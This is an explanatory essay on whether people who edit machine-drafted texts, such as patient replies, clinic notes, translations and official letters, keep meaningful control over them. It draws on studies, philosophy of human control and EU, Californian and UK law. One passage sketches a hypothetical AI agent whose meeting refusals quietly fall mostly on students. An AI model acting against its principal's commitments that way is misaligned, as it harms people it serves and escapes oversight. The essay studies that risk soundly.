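# Does Human Editing of Machine-Generated Text Preserve Meaningful Control?

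## What is post-editing, and what is there to control in a text?

In post-editing, a person revises a machine-drafted text before anyone sends, files or publishes it. Translators have worked this way for decades. Doctors, police officers, journalists and civil servants started more recently, once language models (programs that compose fluent text on request) could write a usable first draft of a letter, report or article. The person who edits the draft usually also signs the final text, and institutions name that person when asked who controls it. Whether that person is in control depends on the editing. An editor has meaningful control if they can, in practice, make the final text say what it should, including when the draft is wrong.

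Suppose a woman writes to her eye surgeon six days after a cataract operation. Her eye is redder than it was yesterday, and she wants to know when she can wash her hair. When the surgeon opens her message, the hospital's software has already drafted a forty-word reply: "Some redness is quite normal after cataract surgery and usually settles down without treatment. You can wash your hair after one week. Please keep using your eye drops as prescribed, and let us know if you have any other questions." The surgeon prefers his patients to wait longer, so he changes "one week" to "two weeks" and sends the reply.

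The case is illustrative but realistic. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a machine's draft, and telling the software what to change. Doctors who edited drafts directly spent an average of 28 seconds per answer and left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged. One of them later recalled a draft that allowed a "head bath" after one week. He would have told patients two weeks, but he left the draft as it was because it was not completely wrong. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias.

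### From the source record to the reader

The surgeon's half minute contains seven steps, though he would probably count two or three. It begins with the source record, which is whatever the draft should report or answer. Here that is the woman's message and her file. For a translator it is the original text, and for a note on a clinic visit it is the recording of the conversation. The machine writes the draft from some part of that record. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied a Dutch academic hospital for sixteen weeks in 2024. One model there sorted incoming messages into four categories. A second model then wrote a reply from the message and selected items in the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medication and coming appointments.

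Those items do not include what the doctor remembers about the patient. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 visits for which software had drafted the note from the conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change with no support in what the model had received. (Several of them work for Abridge, which sells such software.) Post-editing therefore includes adding facts and judgements that the machine never had, as well as correcting its mistakes.

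The next two activities, reading and checking, are easily confused. Reading means going through the draft, while checking means comparing it with the source record by opening the file, replaying the recording or looking at the original. An editor can read a draft carefully without checking any of it. Activity logs are little help in separating the two. The Dutch doctors took a median of 53 or 54 seconds between their last look at the message and the start of a reply when they began from the draft, and 34 seconds when they began from a blank page, but those figures don't show how the extra time was divided between reading and checking.

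Then the editor changes the text, either by typing into it or by instructing the software. Instructing the software can take repeated attempts. In the Indian experiment, doctors needed 134 instructions to revise 51 answers. Next comes sign-off, when a person approves the text and takes responsibility for it. The last step is release, when the text goes out to the patient, the court or the public. In a messaging system, one click both signs off and releases the text, while in a translation agency a second reader may check it between the two steps.

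The Dutch software required doctors to review a draft before sending it. Such a rule ensures that a doctor has the draft on the screen, but not that the doctor checks it. The sign-off is still a formality if the doctor would also have approved a wrong draft.

### How the practice spread

Post-editing began in machine translation. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, trace it to research in the 1990s that aimed to produce better translations in less time. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, described it as common in the translation industry because it was faster than translating from scratch.

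Newsrooms began a similar practice with templates. In March 2014 a program at the *Los Angeles Times* filled a prepared story with US Geological Survey data on an earthquake, and a journalist looked it over and published it within minutes. A templated story can go wrong in only a few places, chiefly the numbers, and an editor soon learns where they are. A language model writes each sentence anew, so an error can appear anywhere and read as smoothly as the text around it.

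*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) dates the arrival of neural translation tools to 2016 and of generative AI tools to 2022. Replies to patients were among the first texts that hospitals had language models draft inside their record systems. Language models later drafted notes of clinic visits, police reports from body-camera audio, official letters and news articles.

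In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 19% of US physicians reported using AI to draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9% in 2024. The share was 28%, up from 21%, for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30%, up from 20%, for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. These figures count physicians who use AI for a task at all, not the share of texts that begin as AI drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* and found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts they were offered.

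Translators have adopted machine output more widely. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies reported using machine translation in 50% of their projects, and independent translators reported using it in 54%. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites earlier figures from the same survey series of more than 30% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. The respondents are mostly European freelancers and small firms, and the figures are their own estimates.

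In the survey, 69% of independent translators use machine translation on their own initiative, but clients also send in 24% of projects already machine-translated. This matters for control because translators who accept a pre-translated file, often at the lower rate that clients pay for post-editing, are less able to throw the draft away and start again than those who chose to generate it themselves.

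### Truth, omissions, emphasis, wording and release

The surgeon's edit corrected a statement. When people speak of checking a text, most probably mean checking whether its statements are true, and a false statement is at least visible on the page. In the Indian experiment, the software's draft denied that surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor changed the "no" to a "yes" and explained that some steps do involve needles. Another had the software delete the sentence, which removed the falsehood but didn't supply the true answer.

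The surgeon's reply has a similar gap, with no question about whether the woman's eye hurts or her sight has dimmed. After cataract surgery, growing redness with either symptom can mean an infection inside the eye. Because an omission leaves no mark in the draft, the editor can find it only by going back to the source record or already knowing what belongs in the text.

Drafted replies seem weak on this point. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared models' drafts with clinicians' replies under eight themes and found that the models had particular trouble asking patients for more information. Drafted visit notes show a similar weakness. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor (2026) reports on a pilot in California in which physicians assessed 356 draft notes on their own visits. They found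 omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. The 18% could be too low, because physicians could report only the gaps they noticed, or too high, because they could count anything they would personally have included.

A real exchange from the Dutch hospital shows an editor dealing with both truth and omission. A patient recovering from norovirus was due to send in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor changed this to four weeks, much as the surgeon lengthened the wait for hair-washing. The doctor also added the name of the test and an explanation of what might follow if the result was high.

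Errors of emphasis and framing are harder to catch, because every sentence in a badly framed text may be true. For example, redness is common after cataract surgery and usually settles. But if a reply opens with that remark and adds no warning, a worried patient will read it as advice to stay at home. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six cancer doctors assess replies that GPT-4 drafted in 2023 to messages from imaginary patients. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or miscommunicated the urgency of the situation, and fewer showed gaps in medical knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the rate is out of date. The type of error still matters, because an editor who checks each statement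 separately can find them all correct and still send the wrong message.

Wording is the easiest of these things to control, and an editor may control it fully while the substance still comes from the machine. Jeong and colleagues class changes to layout, abbreviations and style as non-clinical because they leave the medical content intact. But editors do more than change wording. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and only 9 rewordings in their experiment.

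Another thing to control is whether the text should go out at all. The surgeon could have telephoned, or asked the woman to come in that afternoon. Doctors using the Dutch software could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and they chose the blank reply 42% of the time, which is a real exercise of control over the draft. But both options lead to a written reply, so the doctor has to think of telephoning without being prompted.

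Refusal appears to filter out bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker reviewed 1,570 drafted replies, of which clinicians had used 132. It found 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they discarded. The checker counted errors in the drafts before clinicians edited them, so these figures don't show how many errors in the used drafts were then corrected.

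### What a count of changes can show

The surgeon controlled whether one sentence was true. He accepted the wording and did nothing about the missing questions, the reassuring tone or the choice to reply in writing. He may have considered all three and been content with them, but the final text would look the same either way.

This limits what we can learn from edit distance, a count of how many characters or words differ between the draft and the final text. Changing "You can wash your hair after one week" to "You can wash your hair after two weeks" gives an edit distance of two words, or four characters. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) describes HTER, a measure of this type used in translation research, which counts the edits a post-editor makes to fix the machine's output. The company behind the software in the California pilot divided the number of words added, replaced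 or deleted by the number of words in the finished note. By that formula, the surgeon changed 5% of his reply. The California physicians changed a median of 9% and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

If the surgeon had replaced "quite normal" with "very common" and left the advice about hair alone, he would have scored the same 5%. If the draft had been entirely correct, he could have checked it thoroughly and still scored zero. The amount of editing also depends on the setting. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly every draft they sent, whereas fewer than one in four of the directly edited answers in the Indian experiment changed at all, presumably because general questions that don't concern a particular patient leave less to adapt.

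### Editing a text and approving a decision

A translator who post-edits a contract decides nothing about the contract itself, because the parties have already done that. A bank employee who confirms a machine's refusal of a loan approves a decision, and may see only one line of text. The surgeon's work looks more like the translator's, but his reply includes the decision that nobody needs to examine the woman's eye.

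Chen and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiment. The six doctors first wrote replies unaided and then edited GPT-4's drafts, and the content of the edited replies was closer to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The doctors also agreed with one another more when editing, with agreement rising from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the machine's assessment instead of using its prose to express their own, and they ask whether such a tool supports decisions or makes them.

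A more innocent explanation is that the drafts were much longer than the unaided replies, averaging 169 words against 34. A doctor who keeps most of a long draft also keeps its topics, without necessarily having changed his or her mind about the patient. This makes little difference to the patient, who will not be told to come in if the reply omits that instruction, whatever the doctor thought.

The two activities merge completely where the text consists of the decision's stated reasons. Suppose a housing officer refuses an application and software drafts the letter explaining why. Many legal systems require the authority to give reasons, and a court reviewing the refusal will look at those in the letter. If the officer decided before she saw the draft, the letter may contain grounds she never relied on, and if she read the draft first, it may have determined her decision. Either way, when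 she deletes a sentence about the applicant's income, she changes what the refusal rests on and what the applicant can contest.

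## What separates real review from a formality?

The housing officer's signature looks the same whether she compared the letter with the applicant's file or only glanced at its first line. The two reviews differ in how she would have treated a bad draft. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to define human control over machines in roughly these terms, usually for weapons, cars or risk scores, and their definitions also apply to editing with some adjustment.

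### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted to preserve it but few could define it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process, and even causes its result, but lacks the information or options to change it.

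They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. A system tracks human reasons if changing those reasons, or the facts they depend on, would change its behavior. (The "system" includes people, so in post-editing it means the software, the editor and the procedure that joins them.) The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose, for example, that a viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. The conclusion is true, but the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final because rain had stopped play. The viewer's belief is reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

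Software can be right in the same accidental way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The eye surgeon's reply depended on his view of hair-washing but not on the state of the woman's eye. If she had been developing an infection, she might have sent the same message and received the same reassurance.

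Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine this failing when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon. Editing could easily produce the same split. A software company may know that its drafts tend to omit what a patient mentions in passing, while the doctor who signs the note assumes that nothing is missing. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies tracing to scholarship written with AI, where the person directing the software must have understood the text and must endorse it as their own contribution.

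Tracking is difficult when the reasons don't settle what to write. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that weighing the reasons may not identify one best course. One competent surgeon might say one week and another two, and neither would be mistaken. A draft with either figure contains no error, but it settles a choice that belonged to the surgeon. Kozlovski also finds it unclear whether a person must understand a system's usual behaviour or its inner workings. For an editor, knowing the usual behaviour seems more useful, particularly which mistakes the software tends to make.

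There is also a dispute about whose reasons count and in what sense. A surgeon in a hurry may be content with a draft that leaves out a question about pain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, follow the view that the relevant reasons are those that really hold for a person, whether or not they move that person. One objection is that such reasons might hold for everyone, so tracking them would not show who is in control. They answer that the reasons attach to a role. The reason to ask about pain applies to the surgeon because he is treating this patient, even if he is content with the draft.

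Some of these reasons are visible only across many texts. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as an intention to turn right, from remote ones, such as a plan to get home safely. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. There is a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader, who takes mentoring seriously, would be appalled. An editor approving the refusals one at a time could check each of them perfectly and never see the pattern. Baum and colleagues therefore want people to state their commitments beforehand and inspect the pattern of decisions afterwards.

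### What the editor must have

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and that a person can do this only if they meet four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. On their account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

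Causal power excludes what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An editing tool offers a pseudo-option if its "reject" button brings back the same draft in other words. But an unattractive option is still a real one. By this definition, a translator who could refuse a bad file but would lose the fee has causal power, and the problem is the financial loss.

Several of the obstacles to oversight that Sterz and colleagues list are common in ordinary workplaces. An overseer may have a second role that conflicts with reviewing, like a doctor who must both check drafts and clear an inbox. If every override requires a written report, people may let a wrong output stand to avoid explaining themselves. And when a system works well for a long time, it becomes rational for overseers to attend to something else, which eventually becomes a habit that psychologists call learned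 carelessness.

Sterz and colleagues admit that their conditions are vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and effectiveness comes in degrees, but they leave open how much is enough. Epistemic access is also hard to apply to editing. An editor can have the file open and the training to read it and still miss the error, if that is all epistemic access means. If it means knowing that a particular sentence is wrong, she has it only once she has caught the error, so no one can use the condition to predict whether she will.

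### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Perhaps people cannot do this job at all. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

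1. These policies let a public body use an algorithm for important decisions on condition that a person oversees it.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can reliably recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot.
4. So the condition does not protect the public.
5. Officials and the public nevertheless treat it as protection, and accept tools that they would otherwise question.
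6. So the policies legitimise flawed tools, and shift the blame for their errors onto the people at the front line.

The argument depends most on the third premise, for which Green has a good deal of evidence. Police officers in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. A case in Detroit illustrates the fifth and sixth premises. Police there arrested a man because of a false match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had put the system's error rate at 96%. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the practice of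 advertising a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without saying what the human does.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions and identifications, but a draft, unlike a prediction, can sometimes be checked against a record. Green argues that overseers face an impossible task because judging a prediction is harder than making one. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but an editor can find out whether a patient mentioned chest pain by playing the recording. The third premise is therefore much weaker where a draft reports a record, provided that the editor has the record and consults it. Green's reasoning still applies fully where the draft contains a judgement, such as how urgent a symptom is.

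Wilson and colleagues share most of Green's doubts, but they also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of over a hundred studies that is partly encouraging for editors. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the losses came in decision tasks, while creation tasks showed gains. Drafting looks like a creation task. But a text can improve because of what the person adds, even if nobody catches the machine's errors. The review also found losses where the AI outperformed people and gains where it did not, so human review may help less as the software improves.

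The second premise may also set too high a standard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and the far more demanding goal of outperforming both the person alone and the machine alone. An unreliable editor who catches half the dangerous errors in a batch of letters has still reduced harm. Sterz and colleagues likewise warn against dismissing oversight because it is imperfect, and point to studies in which operators did catch a machine's mistakes. Green also cites one of these studies, in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many errors made by a screening tool.

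Green also argues that even flawless oversight would lend respectability to tools that nobody should use. This seems right, since careful editing can't make an unjust refusal of housing just. But that is an objection to the refusal, and it doesn't show that the editor lacks control over the letter. Only Green's burden of proof still applies to post-editing. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it in the way proposed. An institution that says its editors control their texts should likewise have to show that they do.

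### A working test

To demonstrate control, an institution can test for tracking, which means asking whether this editor, with this time and this source record, would have changed the draft if it had been wrong. The review was real if the editor would have changed it and a formality otherwise, even if the draft happened to be right.

It is too strict to require that the editor would have written the same text alone, because a draft that left no trace in the final text would save nobody any time. Green similarly argues that a tool that may never change anything is useless, in discussing a Wisconsin court that allowed judges to consult a risk score and then upheld a sentence because the score had made no difference to it. A draft's influence becomes a loss of control when the editor would have kept its mistakes as well.

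"Wrong" here should mean the errors that this software could plausibly make in this kind of text, including omissions and misplaced emphasis. Almost any doctor would stop a draft that prescribed bleach, so stopping one proves little. An editor can pass the test for one kind of error and fail it for another. The surgeon passes for hair-washing intervals but, as far as his reply shows, fails for missing questions. Passing is also a matter of degree, which researchers can estimate by planting mistakes in drafts and counting how many an editor corrects.

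Nozick's account also implies that, in real review, the editor would have left the draft's substance alone if it had been right. Someone who rewrites everything on principle will remove many errors, but only by chance, and will probably add some new ones.

To pass, an editor needs at least five things:

- knowledge of the subject, and of the software's habits, sufficient to recognise a mistake;
- access to the source record itself, since a summary by the same software may repeat the draft's mistake;
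- time to open the record and compare it with the draft;
- authority to reject the draft, write another or send nothing;
- a reason to care whether the text is right, strong enough to survive a long run of good drafts.

The first three together give an editor what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and authority is what they call causal power. Caring is the hardest to arrange. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. An editor who lacks any of the five will let some plausible errors through, and an editor who has all five may still overlook some. A missing item is therefore enough to show that a review is a formality, but confirming that a review is real requires testing it on drafts that contain errors.

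### Four cases

A translator compares a machine translation of a contract with the original, clause by clause, finds nothing wrong and signs it unchanged. She has complete control even though her edit distance is zero, because she would have caught a mistranslated clause. European and British data regulators have warned that a reviewer who agrees with the machine too often may not count as a reviewer at all. Green objects to this kind of reasoning, arguing that an algorithm that needs frequent correction should be repaired or withdrawn. The warning also gives editors a reason to change a few harmless words just to look diligent. But the regulators have a point, because a colleague who signed the same translation without reading it would leave an identical file. The translator therefore needs some other evidence that she compared the texts.

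A press officer might rework nearly every sentence of a drafted statement on housing figures, shortening it, removing the jargon and improving the opening, but leaving all the numbers as they were. His edits prove that he read the draft, but not that he checked the numbers against the spreadsheet. If he didn't, he was responding to clumsy prose much as the classifier responded to snow, and he would have missed a wrong figure in a well-written sentence. He controlled the wording, but his review of the substance was a formality. If he did check the figures and found them correct, he is in the translator's position.

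Competence doesn't make up for a missing source record. A senior doctor who signs a discharge letter for a patient she never met, without the notes, will catch an impossible dose or two statements that contradict each other. She will not catch a penicillin allergy that should have been a sulfa allergy, because both are common. Fluent drafts are likely to contain plausible, specific errors like this, and her expertise helps least with those. Her one effective option is to refuse to sign until someone sends her the notes. If the hospital allows this, refusing gives her back control even before she reads the letter.

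The remaining case is an editor who may correct a draft but not reject it. A caseworker, for example, might be able to fix names, dates and sums in a drafted refusal of benefits but have to send it by the end of the day. He passes the test if a date is wrong but fails it if the whole refusal is a mistake, because he isn't allowed to make the only adequate correction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this situation when they say that a person can influence some parts of a process while the morally weightier parts stay out of reach. Being unable to reject the draft may also weaken his reason to care. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash, than those who had one. The experiment didn't measure how hard people looked for errors, but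 a caseworker who believes that the outcome isn't his doing has little incentive to look.

### Is control needed if the draft is reliable?

One objection is that readers care only whether a text is correct. If drafts are nearly always right, why should it matter whether anyone would have noticed a wrong one?

The objection is arithmetically sound. If the editor adds no errors, the number of wrong texts sent out is the number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those that the editor misses. Suppose one hospital sends 10,000 letters a year from drafts of which 1% are wrong, and its doctors catch none of the errors. It sends 100 wrong letters. A second hospital sends as many letters from drafts of which 5% are wrong, but its doctors correct nine out of ten of those, so it sends 50 wrong letters. If the first hospital then buys software that gets only 0.1% of drafts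 wrong, its doctors still control nothing, but it sends 10 wrong letters to the second hospital's 50.

Accuracy and control are thus different properties, and an editor can also have control over a text that is inaccurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack and gets exactly the result intended. The commander acts wrongly but is in full control. An official who deliberately edits a true draft into a false one is likewise in control of the text.

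Control matters to the first hospital because its error rate of one in a thousand is an estimate. It came from comparing drafts with records under particular conditions, and it depends on what the assessors counted as an error. The rate may rise after a software update or a change in the hospital's patients, and doctors who sign without checking will find out late. Good software makes the problem worse because doctors who use it learn to be careless.

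Not every text needs an editor. Green would leave decisions that need little discretion mainly to the algorithm if it has proved trustworthy, and adds that too much human involvement could make them worse. Appointment reminders need little discretion. A clinic that sends them unread and tests a sample now and then is more honest than one that has a nurse approve 400 in a morning. The housing officer's letter needs more discretion because it has to give her reasons for refusing the application, and she has no reasons for a draft to state until she has considered the application and reached a view.

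## What do laws accept as human review?

A ministry in the European Union that publishes a machine-drafted statement on housing figures must disclose this to readers, unless somebody reviewed the text first. A Californian clinic must attach a disclaimer to a machine-drafted message about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read it. European and British data protection law restricts important decisions made by software alone, but not those in which a person takes a meaningful part. Because all these laws remove a duty or restriction when a human is involved, an organisation can benefit from presenting a cursory check as a review. How well the laws protect readers, patients and applicants depends on whether a review in name only would satisfy the wording, and whether anyone outside the organisation could discover that this had happened.

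### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires deployers (people and organisations that use an AI system professionally) to disclose when AI has generated or altered a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

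The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain what counts as review under the EU's AI Act. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will presumably start from them.

A text is "published" if a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read it. Private correspondence and internal documents don't qualify, so the surgeon's reply and the housing officer's letter need no label, whether or not anyone checked them. The press officer's statement on housing figures, a weather institute's storm warning, and a newspaper's machine-written summary of an article about a town council all count as published.

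The European Commission's definition of human review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine a text's substance and at least check its facts. The Commission accepts editorial control as an alternative if a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance and uses that authority in practice. Spelling and grammar checks, review by software, and quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content don't count, and an editorial policy alone isn't enough.

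This definition comes close to the test for tracking. The press officer who reworked nearly every sentence but never opened the spreadsheet would fail, because he checked no facts. The translator who compared every clause and changed nothing would pass, because the Commission doesn't require edits. Of the five things an editor needs, the definition covers knowledge and authority directly. Fact-checking implies a third, access to some source, but the definition leaves out time and a reason to care.

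The minimum review is less effective at catching omissions. Suppose software summarises a council's decision to close a library but leaves out that the council also approved a replacement. The summary would pass a fact-check because every statement in it is true. An editor who properly examined the substance would check the minutes and notice the omission, but a publisher could plausibly claim the exemption after doing less.

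The Commission gives examples of what does and does not count as human review. It accepts a newspaper article under the control of the editor-in-chief, an academic blog after internal peer review, and a translation that a person has reviewed. It also accepts a listed company's sustainability report if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed it, and a public safety warning that an official approved before release. It rejects a website that posts machine-written articles on EU policy with no deliberate review, and a self-published book on climate change that no competent person has examined. It also rejects articles that a second AI system has reviewed and edited while a human checked only the grammar.

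The rejected examples are easy cases because no competent person looked at the substance in any of them. A harder case is an editor who knows the subject and reads the whole article attentively but opens no source. She seems to fail because she didn't compare the facts with anything, though her publisher could argue that she checked them against her own knowledge. The safety warning is also less clear, since an official might approve one in a few seconds during a storm, and the example doesn't specify what the official examined first.

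A text loses its exemption from labeling if software makes substantive changes after sign-off. If a newspaper has software shorten a reviewed article for its app, the short version counts as a new AI text, and the paper must label it or, presumably, have someone review it again. Without this rule, the public could read a text that no editor had approved. The word "substantive" presumably leaves room for automatic comma corrections, but a tool that "improves the style" could easily change a claim, so someone has to check the result.

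### What a publisher has to document

The other half of the exemption, editorial responsibility, means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The publisher must make it easy to find who holds this responsibility and how to contact them, for instance in a website's legal information. With these details, readers know where to send a complaint but not how anyone reviewed the text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, covers how signatories can prove review. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that identifies the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and organisational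 measures behind the review. They may document the review of individual texts but don't have to.

HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft code from March, predicted that publishers would need documented procedures as evidence of human oversight, and the final code does require them. But a document showing that two editors review all articles doesn't show that either of them reviewed a particular article. This gap may be acceptable because a log for every article would burden small publishers, and records of how a journalist checked a story could expose a source, which the code expressly seeks to prevent.

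The rules define review strictly but set a lenient standard for proving it. Under the guidelines, an editorial policy is no substitute for review. Yet the European Commission expects regulators to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which mainly requires a policy for reviewed text. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Organisations that haven't signed must show that they comply in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Activity logs, planted mistakes and other checks can verify a particular review, but the code requires none of them.

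Readers would struggle to notice a review that was only a formality, because the exemption removes the label that might have prompted them to ask. Without a label, they can't tell whether a journalist wrote the text, an editor checked a machine's draft, or nobody looked at it. An obvious mistake may raise suspicion. Otherwise colleagues are best placed to object, as at Politico, where the journalists' union took the publisher to arbitration over its AI tools. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority that supervises the Act, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower).

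### Patient messages in California

*California AB 3030* (2024) covers private messages, which Article 50(4) leaves out. Since January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information have had to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages "read and reviewed" by a licensed or certified health care provider.

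The statute doesn't define "reviewed". It doesn't require the reviewing doctor to open the patient's file or to be the patient's own doctor. Even the Indian ophthalmologist who left a draft unchanged despite disagreeing with it would probably have met this standard, because he had read it.

According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required a disclaimer on every AI-generated message, which could add that a health care provider had reviewed the message. By late June 2024, an amendment had exempted reviewed messages from this requirement, the Medical Board of California (2024) reported.

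One argument for the amendment is that a patient may distrust good advice with an AI warning, even though her doctor has checked it and stands behind it. The exemption also gives clinics an incentive to have a professional read each message. But the earlier version would have told the patient that AI generated the message and that a professional reviewed it, and she could have decided how much to rely on the review. California kept the disclosure requirement for police reports, where SB 524 also makes departments retain the first AI draft.

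Violations are harder to detect here than under the AI Act. The law sets no specific penalties, as Mondaq's *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* points out, and relies on ordinary disciplinary proceedings. Doctors answer to their medical board, which would normally act on a complaint, but a patient who receives a fluent message with no disclaimer has no reason to complain. An investigation may reveal how the clinic produced the message if the advice injures her, but probably nobody will ask if the advice is merely incomplete.

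### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Even where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually ask for a person to intervene. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person took part in the decision from the start, so if a token review counted as taking part, an applicant would lose the right to a proper review.

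The EU's data protection regulators wrote in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that an organisation can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The Spanish regulator repeats the passage in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

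The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. According to a Dutch government paper for the Dutch parliament, the court held that Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the final decision, if that decision depends mainly on an automatically generated probability. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends from scores to drafted text. But if a housing officer's decision to refuse housing depends mainly on a machine-drafted refusal letter, her signature may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

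Britain has written the idea into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria for this in March 2026. In the draft guidance ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
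- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part. These requirements are stricter than those the EU's code sets for publishers, and an official who only glanced at each letter before signing it would not meet them. They are still provisional. The consultation closed in May, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described a statutory code on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

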